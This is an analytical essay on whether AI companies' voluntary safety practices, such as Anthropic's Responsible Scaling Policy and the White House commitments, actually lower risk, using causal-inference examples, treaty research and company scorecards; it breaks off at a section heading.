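# Selection effects in judging whether safety practices make AI development safer

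## Safety practices at AI companies and what it means for one to work

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a range of safety practices, meaning things they do or commit to doing to lower the risk from their systems. Some publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. Some pay outsiders to attack their models before launch, or put filters between the model and its users. Most of these practices began without a law requiring them, which makes them hard to evaluate. A company that volunteers for a safety practice may well have already meant to be careful, in which case it would have had a good record anyway. Statisticians call this problem selection, and it arises wherever people study something that others have opted into, such as diets or treaties.

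Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a well-documented case. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the earliest safety framework, meaning a public policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. If a model became able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse. It would also have to guard more closely against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a copy without any of the company's controls. Anthropic called these stricter protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

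In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Automated classifiers monitored what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered bounties for finding ways around the classifiers. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

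Anthropic had a framework in 2023 and stronger safeguards in 2025. When it reviewed the policy in February 2026, it concluded that the RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). That conclusion depends on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody has observed. The classifiers might have remained a research project because product teams had other priorities and never installed them. Or the same people, with the same worries about bioweapons, might have built the same filters on the same schedule.

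The record fits both the view that safety practices change what AI companies do and the view that companies would have taken the same precautions anyway. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. This was not entirely voluntary, because its policy also requires the protections until Anthropic has established that a model falls well short of the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had decided to start on the protections although its newest model at the time did not require them. The policy may have led Anthropic to start early, or Anthropic may not have needed the policy. Some other companies have since adopted similar filters against bioweapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its influence, but we would also expect it if any large developer with this problem would have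 used a filter.

### Organisational and technical practices

Safety practices exist at two levels. Organisational practices govern how a company makes decisions, and the best known is the safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science of AI risk, describes frameworks as a prominent approach to risk management and notes that they differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests and how much they promise to do about the results. These differences are large, so the fact that a company has a framework reveals rather little about what it has agreed to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that helped to invent the idea, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards on released models, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight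 give conditions for halting development. Most of them concentrate on catastrophes, but the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

Other organisational practices include board oversight, an executive responsible for risk, internal and external audits, whistleblower protection, and disclosure of incidents to the public or the authorities. Most have long histories in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) takes its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, where independent oversight helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

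Technical practices act on the model or on the software around it. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the main ones for preventing misuse. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use other AI systems to spot such requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Refusal training is known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get the model to break its rules. Companies therefore also practise red-teaming, in which a team tries to draw out the forbidden behaviour, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails. Securing the model's weights also helps prevent misuse, because anyone who has them can undo the refusal training.

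Not every company can use every technical practice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who releases a model's weights to the public cannot monitor how people use the model or take the release back. A filter on the company's own servers has no effect on copies that run elsewhere.

Technical safeguards and organisational practices call for different kinds of evidence. An engineer can test a filter by running the same model with and without it and counting the attacks that get through, but nobody can run the same company with and without an audit committee. Organisational practices also affect risk only through other measures, such as a filter or a decision to delay a release. A test showing that the filter works therefore doesn't show whether the framework that required it achieved anything.

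### How the commitments spread

The first big round of promises came on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) reviews the text. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with biological and cyber risks as priorities. They also promised to protect their model weights, tell one another how users were getting around safeguards, and publish more about what their models could and could not do. They did not say how a bad red-team result would affect the decision to release a model. Researchers have since scored how well each company kept these promises.

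Anthropic's RSP addressed that gap by attaching consequences to test results. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, within a few months according to Anthropic. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025. They committed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

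Twelve companies now have a published framework. METR listed them in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*. The texts keep changing, and the changes loosen commitments more often than they tighten them.

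The count depends on what one accepts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. It also lists six signatories that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. Z.ai has since co-written the guide by Tse and colleagues, but that guide advises the whole sector and does not bind Z.ai. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, still listed Z.ai as having no published framework, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish one.

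Twelve of the twenty companies that signed up in Seoul or afterwards had published a framework by December 2025, before a Californian law made doing so compulsory for large developers on 1 January 2026. Companies first chose whether to sign, and then only some of the signatories delivered. Some of the twelve may have anticipated the law, but any comparison between them and the rest of the industry still compares volunteers with everyone else.

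### The causal terms

Saying that a safety practice worked means comparing what happened at a company with what would have happened at the same company without the practice. The unobserved alternative is called the *counterfactual*. It is easy to confuse with the company's own past or another company's record, which people can observe. Neither is an adequate substitute, because both differ from the company's present in ways besides the practice. For example, the company's models are more capable now than they were in the past.

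Suppose, as an invented example, that companies with a framework average two serious safety failures a year and companies without one average six, a gap of four. Suppose also that the companies with frameworks, the *adopters*, would have averaged three failures without them. The frameworks then prevented an average of one failure a year at each adopter. This is the *effect on adopters*, the average change that the practice made in the companies that took it up. The other three failures in the gap are the *selection effect*, the part that would exist even if the practice did nothing. Researchers can find the averages of two and six by counting failures, but no amount of careful counting will show how many failures the adopters would have had without frameworks.

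*Prior intention* is what a company would have done for safety without the practice, such as installing filters or delaying launches. It is one source of the selection effect and the hardest to measure, because intentions are mostly private and companies have an interest in how outsiders see them. They benefit from being thought careful by nature, and also from the belief that their policies constrain them.

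Selection effects can make safety frameworks look less effective than they are. Several of the companies with frameworks also build the most capable models, which create more chances of a serious failure than weaker models do. If that added risk outweighed these companies' greater caution, they could have a worse safety record than companies without frameworks, even if their frameworks prevented many failures.

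### Kept promises, changed conduct, lower risk

When people ask whether a safety commitment worked, they may be asking whether the company kept it, whether it changed what the company did, or whether that change made AI development safer.

Whether a company kept its promise is the easiest question for outsiders to answer, provided the promise is specific, but promises are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause in development. Promises worded this way are hard to break, so outsiders learn little when a company keeps one.

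Whether the promise changed anything depends on what the company would have done without it, so compliance can overstate or understate a promise's effect. If a company promises to red-team every model but would have done so anyway, it keeps its promise and nothing changes. If another company promises a hundred security controls and builds eighty, when it would otherwise have built thirty, it breaks its promise but is much more secure than it would have been. A scorecard of kept promises would rank the first company higher, even though only the second company's promise made a difference.

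A safety practice can change what a company does without lowering risk. Even if Anthropic built its classifiers because of the RSP, it aimed them only at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not claim they would help with anything else. How much harm they prevent even there depends on how much an unfiltered model would help an attacker, which Anthropic has not been able to determine. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial that the company supported had produced ambiguous results.

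A company's safety practices can also affect its rivals. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its safeguards. If they did, the benefit extends well beyond Anthropic, but if they took its caution as a chance to get ahead, Anthropic could become safer while AI development as a whole did not.

### Who needs the answer

Lawmakers have already assumed that safety frameworks have some effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and in California a developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. If frameworks change conduct, a law that extends them to reluctant companies could do a lot of good. If they mostly record what careful companies meant to do anyway, the law may produce little more than documents.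 Even a perfect estimate of the effect on adopters would not quite settle this, because such a law also reaches companies that declined to volunteer, and they may have more room to improve or be more inclined to comply only on paper. Companies need to know whether a practice changes anything because even one that doesn't takes up limited safety staff and engineering time. Philanthropic funders need to know the same thing to choose between, say, a campaign for better frameworks and research on better filters. An investor who only wants to pick the safer company does not need to know this, because a published framework can be a good sign of safety even if it never changed a decision.

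## Theory: how prior intention can create a safety gap that the practice did not cause

Economists use notation that separates a practice's effect on its adopters from the selection effect, and a hypothetical industry with round numbers illustrates it.

### An invented industry of ten companies

Five of the ten companies are careful and five are hurried. Without a certain safety practice, each careful company would have 20 serious failures per 100 releases, and each hurried one would have 50. The practice prevents 5 failures per 100 releases at a careful company and 15 at a hurried one, which has more failures to prevent. Four careful companies and one hurried company adopt it.

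D is 1 for a company that adopts the practice and 0 for one that does not. A company's *potential outcomes* are Y(1), the failures per 100 releases it would have if it adopted, and Y(0), the failures per 100 releases it would have if it did not. Every company has both potential outcomes, but only one comes true, and that is the observed outcome, Y.

| Companies | D | Y(0), without the practice | Y(1), with the practice | Y, observed |
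|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four careful | 1 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| One hurried | 1 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| One careful | 0 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Four hurried | 0 | 50 | 35 | 50 |

An outsider sees only which companies adopted the practice and the numbers in the last column. Adopters average (4 × 15 + 35) / 5 = 19 failures, and the other companies average (20 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 44. The gap is 25 failures, although the practice prevents at most 15 at any company.

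The missing number is the average that the adopters would have had without the practice, which is (4 × 20 + 50) / 5 = 26. It splits the gap in two:

E[Y | D = 0] − E[Y | D = 1] = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 0] − E[Y(0) | D = 1])

25 = 7 + 18

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among companies with". The left-hand side is the observed gap, 44 − 19. The first term on the right is the effect on adopters, 26 − 19. The part in round brackets is the selection effect, 44 − 26, which is the gap there would be between the two groups if neither used the practice.

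Without the practice, a hurried company has 30 more failures than a careful one. Careful companies make up 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters. The selection effect is the product of these two differences, 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18. It disappears if the two kinds of company are equally safe without the practice, or if they adopt it at the same rate. It is largest, at 30, when every careful company adopts the practice and no hurried one does.

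Selection can also hide a benefit. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Angrist and Pischke, derives the same equation from a question about hospitals. In a 2005 American survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 90,049 people who hadn't stayed in hospital rated theirs at 2.07. Hospitals may well have helped these patients, but people who go to hospital are usually sicker to begin with. AI companies might likewise adopt a practice because they already have safety problems, say after a bad incident. If four hurried companies and one careful one had adopted the practice, the adopters would average 31 failures per 100 releases and the rest 26. The practice would seem to add 5 failures when it actually prevented 13.

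### Comparing companies of the same kind

Anyone who knew which companies were careful could get the right answer by comparing careful adopters with careful non-adopters, and hurried adopters with hurried non-adopters. The careful adopters have 15 failures each and the careful non-adopter has 20, a difference of 5. The hurried adopter has 35 and the hurried non-adopters have 50 each, a difference of 15. Since 80% of adopters are careful and 20% are hurried, the average effect on adopters is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 fewer failures.

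This requires researchers to observe intention, and the obvious evidence is what companies write about themselves. Suppose the hurried adopter publishes an earnest statement of values and a researcher classifies the company as careful. The "careful" adopters now average 19 failures, against 20 for the careful company without the practice, so the practice seems to prevent only 1 failure. Misclassifying one company out of ten has hidden most of the benefit, and the hurried group no longer has an adopter, so there is no comparison within that group to correct the mistake.

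Even with perfect knowledge of each company's intention, the method needs companies of the same kind among both adopters and non-adopters. Suppose all five careful companies adopted the practice and no hurried company did. The gap would be 35, with 5 caused by the practice and 30 by selection, but there would be no careful company without the practice to use for comparison.

Having few companies to compare makes this worse, and the careful comparison above rests on only one. If that company's failures occur independently with a 20% chance at each release, it could easily have anywhere from 12 to 28 failures in 100 releases by chance, while the effect the comparison is meant to detect is only 5 failures. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, so real comparisons would have the same problem.

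### What volunteers can reveal about a mandate

The same ten companies show why results from volunteers may not carry over to a law. Suppose the government starts buying AI only from companies that follow the practice. The last careful company and another hurried one adopt it to qualify, while three hurried companies still refuse. The five volunteers are *always-adopters*, companies that adopt without any push. The two that wanted the contracts are *persuadables*, which adopt only if pushed. The three that refused are *never-adopters*, which do not adopt even then. The labels depend on the push, since a company that could do without government contracts might adopt to avoid a heavy fine.

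The practice prevents an average of 7 failures per 100 releases at the always-adopters. It would prevent an average of 10 at the persuadables and 15 at each never-adopter if they used it. A law that made the two persuadables and three never-adopters actually use the practice would prevent an average of 13 failures per 100 releases among the five. If the never-adopters instead filed the paperwork and changed nothing, the average would be 4. Even a perfect study of the always-adopters would find an average of 7, so it would not predict either result.

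The example assumes that hurried companies gain more from red-teaming. But unhurried companies may gain more, because red-teaming helps most where engineers have the skill and time to fix what the red team finds. Such companies may volunteer because they expect to benefit. The effect on volunteers would then be larger than the effect of a law requiring red-teaming.

### How careful companies end up among the adopters

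In the simplest case, the same prior intention leads a company to adopt a safety practice and to act more safely in other ways. For example, people who worry about bioweapons might start a company, hire others who share that worry, and write a safety framework. The worry would also lead them to test for longer and delay launches. Having a framework would then be correlated with a better safety record, even if nobody used the framework after publication.

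Differences in money and staff can produce the same pattern even when companies have the same motives. A company that already employs a large security team can promise to protect its model weights at little extra cost, while a start-up with the same worries may not make the promise because it cannot afford the protection. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies and found that the high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Several of these are among the richest companies in the world, so their scores may reflect wealth as much as commitment. Wealth is easier to observe than intention, though, and researchers can compare companies of similar size.

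A company may adopt a practice after it has already made most of its safety improvements. Suppose a hurried company spends two years cutting its failures from 50 to 20 per 100 releases and then publishes a policy describing its new methods. Anyone who compares it with the other hurried companies will credit the policy with preventing 30 failures per 100 releases, although the whole improvement came before the policy. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a similar case. The Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before countries had ratified it. This timing only suggests that the treaty did not cause those cuts, because governments that expect a treaty may start early. Likewise, an AI company that spends a year drafting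 a framework may change its conduct during that year.

A company can also write the commitment to fit its existing plans. Downs and his co-authors give the example of SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The SALT II treaty required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both sides could keep such limits while doing roughly what they had planned. A hurried AI company could do this as easily as a careful one, by promising no more than 50 failures per 100 releases.

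Comparing strict commitments with lax ones has the same problem. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on treaties, Simmons (2010) describes a finding that peace lasts longer after agreements with demilitarised zones, joint monitoring and outside guarantees. She points out that governments probably write strong agreements when they badly want to settle. The companies with the strictest frameworks may likewise be those that cared most about safety beforehand.

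### Promises that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were responding to scholars who had found that countries mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars concluded that punishment matters little and that the way to improve compliance is through clearer rules, technical help and more openness. Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high but thought selection effects undermined the conclusion.

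They compare it to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not cut them. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

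The board member should have controlled for the difficulty of the music. For treaties, Downs and his co-authors propose *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far a treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In the invented industry, a careful company's promise to have at most 20 failures per 100 releases has no depth, while a promise of at most 15 has a depth of 5. The company could keep either promise perfectly. Measuring depth requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, for which Downs and his co-authors suggest rough substitutes such as the situation when the parties signed or the trend before then.

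Deep promises also need more enforcement. In a model by Downs and his co-authors, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A country will comply only if the other would respond to cheating by suspending the deal long enough to wipe out the gain. A tariff cut of 5% needs a threatened suspension of two periods. The largest cut that any threat can sustain, even a threat never to cooperate again, is about 37%. If nobody is willing to punish cheating, countries will therefore sign only shallow agreements, and their compliance will look excellent.

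This argument fits the history of trade agreements better than that of nuclear arms control. Trade agreements became more demanding over time, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old world trade rules, members had used authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization then made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. But two nuclear treaties from around the end of the Cold War required deep cuts in weapons and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors concede this, though they doubt that the cuts were as deep as they seem, because they would have to be measured against the plans of the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. They chose many of their cases as counterexamples to the rival view, so the article can't show how common shallow treaties are. It does show that a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a promise changed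 anything, especially when the party making the promise also wrote it, as AI companies do with their frameworks.

### How a promise can bind a willing company

Simmons distinguishes between two effects, *screening* and *constraining*, that a single commitment can have. A commitment screens when it imposes a burden before it takes effect, such as the political fight to ratify a treaty. Only a government that means to comply will accept that burden, so it separates sincere governments from the rest. A commitment constrains when breaking it would harm the party that made it, because that prospect can make compliance the better choice for a party that would otherwise have stopped.

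Screening adds to the part of the gap that comes from selection, and constraint adds to the part that comes from the practice's effect on adopters. If membership of a safety scheme became so expensive that only careful companies joined, the selection effect in the invented industry would rise from 18 to 30. Membership would then be an excellent sign that a company is careful but poor evidence that the scheme prevents failures. Political scientists disagree about how much of treaty members' good conduct comes from screening and how much from constraint.

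A company that wants to be safe may still need a rule to constrain it, because its departments have different priorities. A product team might want to launch in March while a security team wants six more engineers, and the managers sincerely favour both. A written rule that a model above some threshold cannot launch without certain protections gives the security team a claim on the budget and the product team a reason to help. The protections are then ready earlier, even though nobody's values have changed. Anthropic credits its own policy with a similar effect.

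Embarrassment is another possible reason. People may not notice that a company has skipped a test, but a broken public promise makes a news story. Simmons cites survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it broke international law. She adds that opinions in a survey do not easily turn into pressure at elections. Similarly, customers and staff who disapprove of a broken promise may not put pressure on the company.

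Breaking a commitment is embarrassing only if outsiders can see the violation. Downs and his co-authors recount that international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea from 1954, but had little success because it was hard to catch a ship in the act. From 1978 a new convention required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can check in port. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. A company's promise to install a certain filter is like the rule on tanks in that an inspector could check it, while a promise to "prioritise safety" is even harder to police than the limit on discharges.

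A commitment may also outlast the intention behind it. Leaders who want to be careful this year may face a rival's launch next year, or a new chief executive may replace them. Prior intention would then produce good conduct only for a while, and the commitment could extend it. Simmons reports research by Leeds and Savun on military alliances over two centuries. About 34% of the alliances ended in opportunistic violation, and violations were more than twice as likely after a large change in a member's power or domestic institutions, or after it had formed a new outside alliance. Many promises therefore survive, but they are weakest when circumstances change, which is also when they would help most. An AI company's promise is also vulnerable because new leaders can rewrite a framework instead of breaking it.

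### A model in which pledges change behaviour

A company might also want to be safe only if its rivals are. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a game-theoretic model in which two companies race for a large prize. Working safely costs money in every round, and a company that works unsafely moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example. But the unsafe company may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. The probability of this is p for a company that never takes precautions.

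The prize is so large that the other payoffs barely matter, and two comparisons determine most of the results. Two safe companies tie and get half the prize each, as do two unsafe companies, but the unsafe pair finishes 1.5 times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. The unsafe pair therefore does better if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or p is below about 33%.

A single company, however, must consider both safe and unsafe rivals. If the prize is worth 1, a company that works safely earns 0.5 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, because the unsafe rival wins the race. A company that works unsafely earns 1.5 × (1 − p) against a safe rival, because it takes the whole prize, and half that against another unsafe company. If a company gives both kinds of rival equal weight, it does better by working unsafely until p reaches about 78%. When p is between 33% and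 78%, then, the companies would be better off if all worked safely, but each has an incentive to work unsafely.

Han and colleagues then let the companies pledge to be safe before they start. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. An honest pledger works safely if its rival has also pledged and unsafely otherwise. Some honest pledgers also punish a rival that breaks its pledge, which slows both companies. A company can also pledge falsely, or refuse to pledge and work either safely or unsafely. The 100 companies in the model tend to copy whichever of these five strategies earns more, and Han and colleagues calculate which ones prevail.

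At low risk, companies that refuse to pledge and work unsafely prevail. In the lower part of the middle range, the companies that prevail keep their pledge and punish those that break it. At higher risks, companies work safely without pledging because of the danger to themselves. The pledge therefore matters only in a limited band of risk, but there it changes conduct, because the same company would work unsafely against a rival that had not pledged. Comparing signatories with other companies could mislead, since in the model the companies that prevail at high risk are safe and have signed nothing.

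The result depends on several conditions. Both companies must agree, each must find out whether the other kept its word, and punishment must hurt the violator a good deal more than the punisher. Otherwise, some companies make pledges they don't keep. An outside institution can punish violators instead, with similar results, though a weaker penalty works less well in the middle range. Existing safety frameworks meet these conditions poorly. Each company writes its own without waiting for a rival to sign, and no company has an obvious way to slow down another that breaks its promise. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's reputation might serve as punishment. The model also leaves out harm to the public. Only the careless company loses anything in a disaster, and it loses only its winnings, so the finding that companies act safely without prompting when risk is high may be too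 hopeful for AI.

People seem to respond to their rivals as the model requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a similar race in pairs. The researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. However, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and those who started unsafely tended to continue. This suggests that conduct depends partly on a stable disposition and partly on what the other side does, although the researchers found both patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed.

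Players who were ahead also tended to be safer, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. If it holds for companies, the leaders in a race might have both the time to adopt safety practices and less reason to cut corners, which would be another way for a selection effect to arise.

### When a practice improves the companies that did not adopt it

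So far we have assumed that each company's failures depend only on its own choice. But engineers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals copy filters that work. These spillovers can hide a real effect, because the comparison companies improve too.

Suppose the five holdouts in the invented industry never officially adopt the practice but copy all of it. The careful one now has 15 failures per 100 releases and the four hurried ones have 35 each, so the holdouts average 31 instead of 44, and the gap between them and the adopters shrinks from 25 to 12. The practice now prevents an average of 10 failures per 100 releases across the industry, more than before the holdouts copied it. But a researcher who compares careful adopters with careful holdouts, and hurried adopters with hurried holdouts, finds the same failure rates in each comparison and wrongly concludes that the practice does nothing.

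Economists who study pollution have encountered this problem in voluntary programmes that teach companies cleaner methods. Lange (2008) writes in a working paper for the US Environmental Protection Agency that the usual evaluation assumes that what participants learn does not spread to other companies. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that it probably will spread, and that after the early phases of even a successful programme it may be impossible to detect a difference between participants and others. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) conclude in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* that standard methods misjudge a programme's impact when such spread occurs.

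There is some evidence that such learning happens. Bui and Kapon (2012) found in *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior* that information spillovers significantly increased the reductions in toxic releases from pollution-prevention programmes. The information travelled mainly through industry networks rather than between neighbouring plants. The leading AI companies form a small industry whose staff often know one another, so safety techniques could spread quickly. Lyon and Maxwell expect programmes to spread techniques only when the information is not commercially sensitive, so a method for blocking questions about bioweapons may spread more easily than one that reveals how a company trains its models.

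Rivals might also respond to caution by hurrying. If each holdout had 7 more failures per 100 releases because it saw a chance to overtake the adopters, the holdouts would average 51 and the gap would widen to 32. Comparing adopters with similar holdouts would put the benefit at 14 failures prevented per adopter. But the industry as a whole would have no fewer failures, since the five adopters would have 7 fewer each and the five holdouts 7 more. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen it. This gives a little reason to expect rivals to copy caution rather than exploit it, though the players were not running companies with investors.

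Detecting either kind of spillover requires a comparison with companies that the practice could not have affected. An economist studying factories can look for an industry or a region without the programme. The developers of the most capable AI models all watch one another, so the practice could have affected any of them. Researchers could instead compare these companies with themselves before any had adopted the practice, but they would then be comparing today's models with much weaker ones.

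## Scorecards that compare AI companies

Comparing companies that adopt a safety practice with those that don't requires a record of what each company does. Researchers and campaigners have compiled such records by scoring companies against lists of safety practices. Their scorecards show when companies with a certain practice, or members of a certain club, score better than the rest, but they don't establish that the practice or the club made the difference.

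### Scoring the promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator describes, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

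The average company earned 53.3% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Some promises were easy to keep. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway, so this promise had almost no depth in Downs and his co-authors' sense. The companies had promised watermarks or other labels to show that AI had made an image or recording. Companies whose AI made neither images nor recordings got full marks by default, which helped to raise the average for this commitment to 92.2%.

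The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the text lists among eleven companies with no points for weight security but the table of scores lists with all three. The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%) without Palantir's three, and 11 (22.9%) with them. Both averages may understate how well companies guard their weights, because publishing the details of a defence can help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything.

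A point also does not mean that a company's conduct was good overall. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule.

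The scores measure how far each company publicly kept its promises. They cannot be used to tell what signing changed, because the researchers scored only companies that had signed, and only after they signed. The team's automated search also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing before it signed.

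### Forum members and early signatories

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much better than the other signatories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members average 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The members also fill the top six places. If someone had drawn the six members out of a hat, the chance of this would have been

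6/16 × 5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 × 2/12 × 1/11 = 1/8,008

This makes luck a very poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether the Forum caused the high scores, because its members were not chosen at random. Suppose that in the invented industry of ten companies, the five careful ones adopt a practice that does nothing. They will still have the five best records, because they were already careful. The same calculation still gives a chance of 1 in 252, so strong selection can make these probabilities small just as easily as a strong effect can.

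Companies that signed early also scored higher, with an average of 69.0% for the July 2023 signatories and 44.6% for the September ones. This mostly repeats the finding about Forum members, because all six of them signed in July. The only other July signatory, the start-up Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. If signing early had itself improved companies, we would expect Inflection to have benefited too, but a single company is weak evidence.

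Wang and colleagues favour a selection explanation, hypothesising that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell other kinds of software, and the researchers point out that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. They also consider whether the July companies had more time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months.

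Differences in business do not fully explain the scores, since Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all build their own models and average only 39%. Money could be the reason, because these three are far smaller than most Forum members, but Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and scored 13.3% and 50.0%. To separate these explanations from the effect of membership, a researcher would want a rich company that builds leading models and stayed out of the Forum, and there is hardly one among the sixteen signatories.

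The Forum may well have helped its members. It has published technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Its four founders average 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months at the evidence cutoff, both scored 66.7%. The gap could exist because longer membership improves a company's safety practices, or because the companies keenest on safety founded the Forum.

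One indicator also gave companies a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Seven companies got this point, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Without this indicator, the gap between members and other companies shrinks from 34 percentage points to 32. Also dropping the indicator on sharing information with other companies, which all six members met, shrinks it to about 30. The overlap between membership and the scoring therefore explains only a little of the gap.

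Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish reports, for instance six months after making a commitment, to clarify whether they are acting differently than they would have without it. Because companies would write these reports themselves, the reports would be more convincing if they included budgets and launch plans from before the commitment, which are harder to embellish afterwards.

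### The AI Safety Index

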